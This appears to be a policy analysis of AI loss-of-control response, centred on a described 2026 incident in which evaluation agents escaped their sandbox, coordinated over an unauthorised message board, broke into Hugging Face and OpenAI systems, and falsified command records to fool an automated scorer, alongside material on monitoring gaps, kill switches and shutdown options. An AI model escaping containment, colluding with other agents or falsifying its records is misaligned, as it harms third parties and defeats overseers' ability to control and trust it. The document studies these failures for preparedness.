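The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft added that its outage did not stem from AI or AI agents. The only connection to AI that an official described was indirect. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations were hurrying to fix them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after these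 fixes, and that this had happened at the NSA.

Many people had already begun to connect the outages with AI. On 18 November, Mathis (2026) reported in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* that the outages had set off panic-buying. The official explanations were plausible but short. When the Associated Press asked for more detail, Microsoft had nothing to add immediately and the other companies did not comment. A week later, the AP learned of a real cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system. A person familiar with the breach said the CIA had resolved it, but it was not clear who was responsible.

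This makes it hard to set an escalation threshold. If the threshold had been the amount of visible disruption, the events of the week of 11 November might well have triggered an emergency plan, even though they seem to have been caused by bugs and bad updates. If officials had required proof of an attack, they would have had to wait while seven organisations investigated their own systems, and a real attacker could have used that time. Colonial avoided this problem because it could shut down its own pipeline on suspicion. A government that wants to disconnect other people's systems needs a stronger justification, and usually has to know more about the cause.

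### What carries over to AI

The most useful precedent is Colonial's rule that any employee can stop work. A company that runs AI agents could give its engineers the same authority, so that they can stop a misbehaving system without waiting for an executive. Ransomware gangs often get into a network through a partner group that breaks in first, and Mandiant found that the median time for the partner to hand over access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. That is too little time for a manager to approve a response, so defenders have to act on the first minor alert or let an automatic system do it. Both options lead to more false alarms, and precautions can be disruptive. At Colonial, a single one stopped the fuel supply for five days.

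Keeping records for longer would also help with AI. A company that keeps logs of its AI agents' actions for only 90 days may be unable to reconstruct a problem that began a year earlier. Companies should make it easy for outsiders to report problems too, since outsiders reported the intrusion in about a third of Mandiant's cases, and FireEye alerted SolarWinds to its breach.

Ransomware is a poor guide to AI loss of control, because criminals announce themselves to make the victim pay, while an AI system evading control would seldom have a reason to reveal itself. The hacking group Volt Typhoon is a closer parallel, because it gained by staying hidden until it was ready to act. Paul Christiano's "bang" scenario follows a similar pattern.

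Most cybersecurity also assumes that the threat is an intruder who should not be in the network at all, so defenders know to remove any intruder they find. An AI agent inside a company normally has a valid account and permission to use it, whereas Volt Typhoon and the North Korean workers only pretended to have them. Defenders would have to decide whether an authorised system was still doing what its owners wanted, and looking for unusual logins or unfamiliar software might not help them decide.

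The victims of SolarWinds discovered the attack late but were able to recover, because the spies took information and left the agencies able to work. After 22 months, officials could still disconnect the software, rebuild their networks and carry on governing. An AI system that had 22 months to copy itself, or to become essential to the people who would have to shut it down, might make such a recovery impossible.

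## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to score well on a test of hacking skills. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Its security team found the intrusion and cut the agents off by the third day, without knowing whose they were. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to realise the agents were its own, although some of its staff had seen signs of trouble in May.

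OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of automated agents carrying out an attack without authorisation. People regained control without extreme cost, so it was a control incident rather than a loss of control. But it tested every stage of a response, and both companies published accounts of what they saw and when.

### From the first signal to the culprit

The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. The last column shows how many days before or after 20 July each event occurred, 20 July being the day the company linked its agents to the break-in.

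| Date | What happened | Who knew | Distance from the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet against the rules | An internal team at OpenAI | 55 days before |
| 27 June | A security tool flags scanning inside OpenAI's research network; on-call staff let the evaluation run | OpenAI's on-call responders | 23 days before |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity brings down an internal software service; staff make partial fixes over the next two days | OpenAI's incident responders, from 5 July | 16 days before |
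| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations | OpenAI | 13 days before |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Apparently nobody | 12 days before |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, by 13 July | 9 to 7 days before |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by unidentified AI agents | The public | 4 days before |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data | Both companies | 3 days before |
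| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the evaluation | OpenAI's responders | 1 day before |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack | Both companies | – |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement | The public | 1 day after |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model mainly responsible | OpenAI | 5 days after |

The alert of 27 June came 14 days before the break-in began and 23 days before attribution. Stopping the evaluation during those two weeks might have prevented the attack. It might also have made no difference, because OpenAI could have restarted the evaluation later with the same model, as it did after the outage.

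OpenAI took another four days to recognise its own part in the attack after Hugging Face described it publicly. The exact date of its first enquiry is uncertain. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the programmer Willison (2026), uses a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference to date the enquiry to 16 July, a day earlier than the technical report does.

The detection lag depends on what counts as recognising the problem. The alert of 19 July came 11 days after the agents returned to the internet on 8 July and 54 days after the first sighting in May. The June alert is hard to classify because it reached people who understood roughly what the agents were doing and could recommend stopping the evaluation. They did not think the agents' behaviour was serious enough to stop the evaluation.

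Weekends may have played a part too. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a Saturday or Sunday, and so did the first two days of the break-in. OpenAI does not mention this as a factor, but Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### Why the early signals went no further

In late May, a team noticed two warning signs. An agent was using an improvised message board, through which agents meant to work separately had begun to communicate, and there had been internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI has not named the team or said whom it told. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it did not yet understand what these signs meant for containing its models.

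On 27 June, responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. They also found the message board. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice, but the scanning probably caused less concern than it would have elsewhere because a test of hacking skills is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking.

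Agents had gained administrator access to the internal software service the day before. Responders discovered this on 5 July, after the service failed. This time they opened a security incident, took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board, which on-call staff had identified eight days earlier.

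To these leaders, the problem therefore looked like a software flaw. Their fixes closed the route the agents had used, and rebuilding the service happened to wipe the message board. The fixes did not address the agents' tendency to look for another route. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

Some of this can happen even when everyone judges sensibly. Suppose a company starts with a 1% suspicion that its agents have escaped, and then three independent warning signs appear, each five times as likely if the agents have escaped as if they haven't. One sign raises the probability to about 5%, which few people would treat as an emergency. All three raise it to about 56%. If three teams each see a different sign, they may all continue a run that they would have stopped if they had seen all three.

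SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, describes a similar problem with the agents' early reconnaissance, in which each probe was too faint to meet the threshold for escalation. It recommends planting decoys, such as fake credentials and servers. Legitimate users have no reason to touch a decoy, so a single contact is a much stronger warning than a single scan. OpenAI has since begun to add such tripwires.

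That explanation is only a partial excuse, because by 5 July responders had proof that agents had taken over an internal service, which is much stronger evidence than a faint probe. OpenAI says in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a shorter account published the same day that they "should have".

OpenAI also measured a slower warning sign, but only afterwards, when it reviewed the records of a training run that had helped produce the research model. Agents had increasingly probed parts of their environment unrelated to their tasks, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had also increased. No outage or alert marked this trend, so it resembled a quiet problem within what later became a visible incident.

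### How Hugging Face analysed the attack

Hugging Face responded faster than most victims of intrusions. The first known theft of data from its internal systems was on 11 July, and Hugging Face had cut off the agents by 13 July. In Mandiant's figures for 2025, victims who detected an intrusion themselves took a median of nine days to do so.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort through its security data and separate real warnings from routine noise. The company discovered the attack when this system connected several weak signals, which OpenAI had failed to do across its teams. Hugging Face closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines.

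The defenders then used AI analysis agents to work out what the attacking agents had done. The analysis agents reconstructed the timeline from a log of more than 17,000 events, listed the credentials that the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours, when it would usually take days.

At first, the safety filters of commercial models blocked the defenders' requests, which had to include real attack commands and malicious code for analysis, because the filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. Hugging Face does not say how long the refusals delayed the work. The delay was probably short, since the whole analysis still took only hours, but many victims would not have the staff and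 hardware to run a large model themselves, as Hugging Face did.

One advantage of the switch was that the attack data and stolen credentials never left the company. Hugging Face now advises defenders to choose and test such a model before an emergency. It does not want commercial providers to drop their safeguards, which also hinder real attackers. Providers could instead approve trusted defenders in advance, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the incident. The outside investigators who later worked at OpenAI's offices also ran into its filters, until the company gave them a model version without filters.

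When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it still did not know which model was behind the attack. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable model without restrictions, but did not mention that the attack might have come from an AI company's own test. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police, and readers of the disclosure would probably have assumed that a criminal was responsible.

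### How OpenAI made the link

OpenAI discovered that it was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face because its agents had also attacked OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts. This activity had played no part in the break-in.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | The security tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors |
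| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of an underlying machine |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:34 | Agents solve the task that the evaluation had set |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the evaluation |
| 20 July, 00:55 | Responders delete the administrator account |

Five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs, during which the agents gained most of this access. An attacker with credentials for the monitoring system might be able to stop it from detecting their activity, but OpenAI reports no sign that the agents tried to do this.

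As at Colonial Pipeline, responders started to contain the problem before they knew its full extent. In the first hours of 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages. By 23 July staff reported that they had stopped all work involving the research model and closely related models, but on 29 July, ten days after the alert, they found one last version running on OpenAI's own computers.

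The attack was traced to its source through a routine request to cancel login credentials. Responders found credentials for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they contacted the company on 20 July so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its evidence.

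Each company had part of the answer. OpenAI had first contacted Hugging Face three days earlier, on 17 July, but only to ask whether it was among the victims. If Hugging Face had already found the server's name by then, which is unclear, the two companies could have solved the case that day by comparing a short list of addresses and accounts. OpenAI disclosed its involvement the day after it made the link. Whether any law required it to do so is a separate question.

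OpenAI's first public explanation needed correcting. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had broken in to obtain solutions to the test, and it called the main one a "pre-release model". A week later it said this was a research prototype that it had never meant to release. In August, outside investigators concluded that the agents had been trying more to learn how the automated scorer worked than to obtain the answers. OpenAI had identified the source of the break-in within a day of looking in the right place, but establishing why the agents had broken in took another five weeks.

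### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. Three researchers spent a total of six days at its offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Around 95% of those 700 ran on the research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with some of its safeguards switched off for the test.

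The attack grew very quickly. Before it began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them soon joined in. No human team could have read the messages as they arrived. But many agents wrote openly in their reasoning that they were acting outside their task, so an automated monitor reading this reasoning would have had plenty of evidence to detect.

OpenAI already ran monitors of this kind on much of its other work, but not on these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company improved its monitoring with knowledge of this incident, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well the system would catch a different one. An earlier alert would also have helped only if the response had been different from the one on 27 June.

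The investigators also found that agents had falsified part of the record in about 7% of the transcripts they checked, so that it showed one command when the agent had run another. All the examples they found were small and obvious tests, aimed at fooling the automated scorer rather than people, but the investigators could not rule out subtler cases. After SolarWinds, some agencies could not reconstruct events because they had not kept their records, whereas investigators of AI agents may have complete records and still be unable to trust all of them.

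The inquiry had considerable limits. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. They could not question the research model, which the company had locked away. OpenAI did not pay them, but it provided computing credits they valued at about $400,000. They say their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting choices, but they stand by their conclusions.

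The investigators had roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but were not confident they would have caught it. These problems are also a reason for some caution about Hugging Face's fast reconstruction, which relied on AI analysts too.

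The biggest limit on judging OpenAI's response was the scope OpenAI set. It covered the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July, but not the sighting in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems or the quality of OpenAI's investigation. The explanation of why staff missed or tolerated the early signals therefore comes from OpenAI, although it also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its key findings.

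### Pauses, new rules and a halt system

On 18 August OpenAI announced a pause in reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. It used the time to test and strengthen its security. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023. Its rival Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented behaviour that might call for such a pause. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when the company published its findings on 26 August.

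OpenAI also changed its escalation rules and now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they train or are evaluated with access to tools. The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers.

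The second 30-minute rule makes stopping the default response to a serious alert, so work continues only if someone finds a sufficient reason. On 27 June the evaluation continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. But responders still have to agree on what a false alarm is. The scan in June was real, and the rule would not have changed the outcome if staff could dismiss an alert because "it's only a hacking test". OpenAI says it is developing a list of behaviours that require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents, which would help responders agree on this.

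The next test came within weeks, on 20 September. An agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the live internet and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). In its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe, OpenAI had assumed this could not happen. The company stopped the run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models while it fixed the gap and looked for others. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

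In May, unauthorised internet access had not led to a general halt. OpenAI began training the research model a couple of weeks later, on 11 June according to Willison, and did not fully stop it until 25 July. In September, a similar event stopped work on the company's most capable models. This response was a large improvement, but the event is less reassuring about prevention, because an agent got past controls that OpenAI had spent the summer strengthening. In October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company would no longer allow its frontier models to use the internet during training.

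The September incident also raised doubts about whether OpenAI could stop a model on command. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported in its headline that the kill switch had failed. OpenAI had been developing a company-wide tool to halt evaluations since the summer. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

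The times from 19 July allow an estimate of how much these changes would help. If the first notification had taken the full 30 minutes, the responders' assessment another full 30 minutes, and the halt 35 seconds, the agents would have stopped at about 13:04, an hour after the alert, instead of some time after 17:37. They read the stored secrets more than an hour and a half after 13:04.

The halt system would have made no difference on 27 June, because nobody ordered a halt. Hardly any of the 23 days between that day's alert and attribution were spent switching systems off. A faster halt system mainly helps an organisation that has already become quicker at deciding to use it.

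### A contained incident or a late discovery

On one reading, the most important safeguards worked. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets that its users download. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or products. The agents obtained some private data and code and misused a few accounts on other services, but they were pursuing a narrow goal and did not try to cause wider harm. OpenAI had also switched off protections that its public products have. When it later ran the same kind of evaluation with its usual instructions and software in place, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

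This reading is fair about the damage, but the incident is weaker evidence of good containment, because luck helped. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators the investigators had identified, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, and activity then dropped sharply. The investigators could not find out why the agents stopped. Hugging Face's defenders might have had a harder time on 13 July if those agents had still been running.

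On the other reading, the incident is evidence that an attack can be visible to everyone while its source remains unknown for days. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot", though politicians may not have treated it as one. The delay is harder to explain away than the harm, because the conditions for attribution were unusually good. The agents were running on OpenAI's own computers, which had logged much of what they did. The victim had published a description of the attack and was in contact with OpenAI. Even so, OpenAI connected the attack to its agents only after agents set off an alarm by attacking something else.

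The agents also did little to hide from people, since the deception that investigators found was aimed at an automated scorer. A government should expect to need more than nine days to trace a model that is hiding on rented servers abroad when several companies hold the logs.

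## Whether a government could stop an escaped AI: RAND's exercise and a study of power shutdowns

No government has had to stop an AI system that escaped from its developer. The evidence on whether a government could comes from crisis exercises, studies of the law and cases in which officials used existing powers for something similar. It suggests that the US government can act against an AI company that cooperates, but that if the system is running on computers whose owner is unknown, unwilling or deceived, officials might spend the first days working out what they are allowed to do.

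### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

In 2025 RAND ran a crisis exercise called Robot Insurgency four times over about two months. Players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of senior officials that advises the US president, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Players spoke for their assigned departments but did not have to imitate any real office-holder. Each run took two hours and needed no preparation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reported the results that October.

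| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

The former officials included deputy secretaries from several administrations, but two-thirds of the players were analysts from RAND and other organisations. The fourth run was the only one in which every player was counted as a current or former official.

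The story has two turns. In the first, someone has attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems for water and power supplies. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and there are reports of similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible, but the players have to advise the president on how to respond and how to prevent another attack. Their options include military action against suspected states and shutting down digital systems.

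The second turn takes place a week later, when the government knows that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems around the world and have begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals. The players review their first recommendations and choose new ones.

### How the suspected attacker changed the response

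In all four runs, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, the players considered it an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, the players wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If an AI system was acting on its own, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks before the AI spread further.

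A government cannot easily mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. The players also worried about further attacks, and said that uncertainty about them would push them towards more aggressive action. This is dangerous because force against the wrong suspect could destroy the cooperation they would need if the culprit turned out to be an AI system.

The players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Colonial Pipeline and CISA had also acted before they knew who was responsible, but on systems they had authority over. Most of the machines the players wanted to shut down belonged to private companies.

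### The gaps the players found

The players did not know how they would carry out such a shutdown. In every run they questioned whether the United States could switch off computer-controlled machinery on a large scale. They would have preferred to switch off only the riskiest machines, but they did not know which ones those were. They also had no list of infrastructure to unplug first, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which is far too general for an engineer to work out what to disconnect.

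Many of the robots might come from foreign manufacturers, whose help the government would also need. Some players suggested building physical off switches into these robots, since compromised software might ignore a command to stop. In two runs, the players raised concerns about security and civil rights. A switch that lets a government turn off millions of products could also be useful to an attacker.

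The players wanted to capture copies of the AI model and study them quickly, but most people with the expertise to do this are employed by AI companies. The government would also depend on the owners of the affected networks to tell it what the agents were doing. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the government might not be able to coordinate its response by ordinary phone or internet. Players in all four runs wanted a back channel to China, set up in advance so that the two governments would already have discussed the threat.

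In every run, at least some players wanted AI research to continue through the attack because they expected to need AI to defend against it, but that would be difficult if the government was isolating data centres. Some players thought civilians should help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment the country needed to recover.

### What a role-played exercise can show

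An exercise like this is good at finding missing plans. When experienced officials ask what to unplug and nobody can tell them, there is a reasonable chance that no usable list exists. Some agency may have a list that the players had never seen, but checking would be easy, and it is better to find out in a two-hour meeting than during an attack.

The exercise is not evidence that AI agents could carry out such an attack, because its designers assumed that they could. They chose loss of control because its potential harm is large, and they acknowledge that how it might happen is unclear. RAND mostly invited people who worked on AI policy, had an interest in it or came from agencies it might affect, so the players were not a random sample of officials. Players did not have to pay for anything in the game, so their long list of wanted capabilities does not show which to buy first. RAND plans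 to run the scenario again and give players some of these capabilities, to see whether they help.

The script also removed two of the hardest parts of a real response. Twenty-six deaths made it clear that there was an emergency, so the exercise did not test detection. The players also learned the cause with certainty after a week, whereas OpenAI had needed nine days to recognise its own agents from its own logs. The exercise would be harder, and probably more realistic, if the intelligence agencies still disagreed about the cause in the second turn.

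### When cutting the power would help

One way to isolate a data centre, as the players suggested, is to cut off its electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues at Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab (2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could do this quickly within the law. The paper treats a power cut as the last of six steps because it is the costliest and least precise.

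| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the system | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it from networks and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
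| 4. Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, cannot be reached or is compromised |
| 5. Force others to cut its network connections | Internet carriers and exchanges, and the site's operator | There are many firms to reach, and one missed connection is a problem |
| 6. Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

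The study focuses on a moderately dangerous system that runs on hardware people can identify but that no developer can switch off. It does not focus on a threat to civilisation, because officials might simply ignore the law in that case.

In its example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading AI model and adapts it for commercial hacking work. The firm runs the agent on rented capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring detects nothing. It also creates so many extra credentials that nobody has a complete list of them to cancel. The original developer cannot help, because its licence controls what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no access to the agent or the hardware.

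This loss of control stays quiet for weeks and becomes noisy only when someone outside the firm discovers the damage, after the first three steps have already failed.

Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why the earlier steps might fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, or unable to. The AI system may have compromised the monitoring and credentials that people would use to stop it. Or people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. If these were independent and each happened one time in ten, all four would happen together only once in 10,000 cases. But a capable system could cause several of them itself, for instance by deceiving or threatening the people in charge. Safeguards that look independent might therefore fail together.

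The middle range may also be narrow. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to stop an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so it could run in many places. The agent in their example already has access to hundreds of organisations. A power cut would stop it only if none of them had suitable computers or it could not move the model there. That is plausible for a very large model today, but the middle range will shrink as smaller models become more capable.

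### Courts, generators and the grid

If a private firm refuses to act, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that power grid rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, and that their drafters did not foresee a building whose computers could harm people thousands of miles away. A judge might eventually order a disconnection under existing law, but the agent might have copied itself by then.

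A court order could still fail after officials obtained it. Colgan and colleagues identify five failure modes, including difficulty physically locating the agent, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Officials would have to locate the agent first, because they cannot ask a court to disconnect a building they have not found. Data centres that only run models are smaller and less conspicuous than those that train them. One building may also house many customers' computers, and cutting its power would stop all of them.

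Backup power is a problem because data centre operators install it to keep computers running when the grid fails. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which it did so. In July 2024, equipment on a transmission line in Northern Virginia failed and 60 data centres switched to their generators at the same moment (Quartz, 2026). The sudden loss of 1,500 megawatts of demand forced the grid operator and the local utility to scramble to prevent widespread blackouts. About 40 Virginia data centres also switched to generators in February 2025 after a fault on a high-voltage line.

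Suppose, as an invented example, that a court takes two days to issue an order, the utility takes four hours to disconnect the site and the generators have fuel for 48 hours. The AI system then keeps running for 100 hours, or just over four days, after officials go to court. If it needs one day to copy itself elsewhere, the order comes too late. Even if the court ordered the utility to act instantly, the generators would keep the system running for two days after the disconnection. The court would also have to order the data centre's operator to switch off the generators, and an operator who obeyed that order could switch off the computers instead. This is why Colgan and colleagues call cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop".

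The Virginia incidents also suggest that disconnecting many large sites at once could endanger the local electricity supply, though disconnecting one building probably would not. A government that did not know which of 60 buildings held the agent might be tempted to disconnect them all, but it would have to do so gradually to protect the grid, which would give the agent more time.

The US Energy Department has emergency authority over the grid under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that the department has generally used it to let power plants run as much as they can during heat waves and cold snaps. In July 2026 it applied the authority to data centres. *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) reports that the aim was to leave more grid power for residents' air conditioning. Grid operators told Spotlight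 PA that they had not yet needed to use the new authority. Even if they had, the data centres would have kept working on backup generators. The authority was meant to keep electricity flowing, so it would be awkward to use for stopping a computer.

### Technical options against a system that has spread worldwide

Cutting the power to one building would achieve little against a system already running in many countries. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme measures for that situation: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet and the use of specialised "tool AI" against the rogue system. Vermeer chose measures that a country could in principle take alone and at short notice.

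The first two would do enormous damage. An electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth can disable electronics and power grids across a very large area, including those that hospitals depend on. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosion for the start of a war. Shutting down the internet would interrupt payments, supply chains and the communications officials need to respond. The shutdown would slow the AI's spread and separate its copies, but would not switch off a copy already running on a local computer.

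Specialised AI would be less destructive if it worked. However, to find the copies, it might have to enter other people's computers without permission, as the rogue system had done. Its operators would also need to be confident they could control it, soon after someone had lost control of another AI system.

The players in the Robot Insurgency exercise ran into the same problem in the second turn. They wanted to attack the AI agents but were unsure how best to do it, and their suggestions ranged from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. A government would need to be more certain before using a more destructive option, but waiting would give the system more time to spread. In a quiet loss of control, where ministries and companies had come to depend on AI, these measures would make no sense because they would destroy the services that people were trying to take back.

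### Who must be told

A government can only use its powers if somebody tells it about the problem. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025), also from RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. AI companies' published safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a risk. Governments had no shared view of the best warning signs and relied mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring. The report recommended that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns.

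California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The statute defines four kinds of incident, and the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face does not fit any of them well.

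| Incident under SB 53 | Whether the July breach fits |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury | No, because there were no reported injuries |
| A catastrophic risk causes harm; the law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | No, because the harm was far smaller |
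| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | No, for lack of any reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The breach probably falls outside the first three categories and on the edge of the fourth. It could count as the fourth because the agents used stolen credentials, communicated in ways the rules did not allow and falsified some records of their commands. But investigators found that the falsification was aimed at an automated scorer, and the agents were taking a test of hacking skills. OpenAI could also deny that a theft of limited data demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

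This is a weakness in a law meant to give early warning. A developer could lose control of a model for months without having to report it under the third category, if nobody was hurt. The fourth category doesn't require injury, so it is the most useful for a quiet loss of control. But it covers deception by a model, so it would miss cases where a ministry can become dependent on an AI system that has never deceived anyone.

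New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it did not apply in July. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by The Paypers.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI fits the breach better. Companies that sign it, as OpenAI has, agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, expressly including cyberattacks, within five days of learning that their model was involved. But the code is about models on the European market, and OpenAI never released the research model that ran most of the attacking agents. The strongest argument that the code required a report is probably that a few of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

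None of these deadlines would have made OpenAI disclose its involvement sooner, because it told the public the day after discovering that involvement. The deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, so they don't shorten the time it takes to notice one.

The reporting deadlines could have mattered if the law had covered the earlier signs. If the scanning that OpenAI's staff saw on 27 June had been a reportable incident, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, 11 days before the break-in began. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, when the attack was already under way. The definition of an incident therefore matters at least as much as the deadline. A broad definition would produce many reports about harmless events, and the office receiving them would need enough experts to tell which were serious.

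### Who may act

California's emergency office receives reports under SB 53, but the law gives it no authority to switch off a model. The European Commission has more power over companies. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a provider that does not comply. Fines give a company a strong reason to obey, but they can't stop a copy that the company does not control.

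Some emergency powers in the United States also depend on attribution. Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communications facilities after proclaiming a war or threat of war. That condition might have been met in the first turn of RAND's exercise, when players suspected China. It is less clear that an AI system acting for no country would meet it. Identifying who was responsible could therefore determine which powers the president had, as well as which response was wise.

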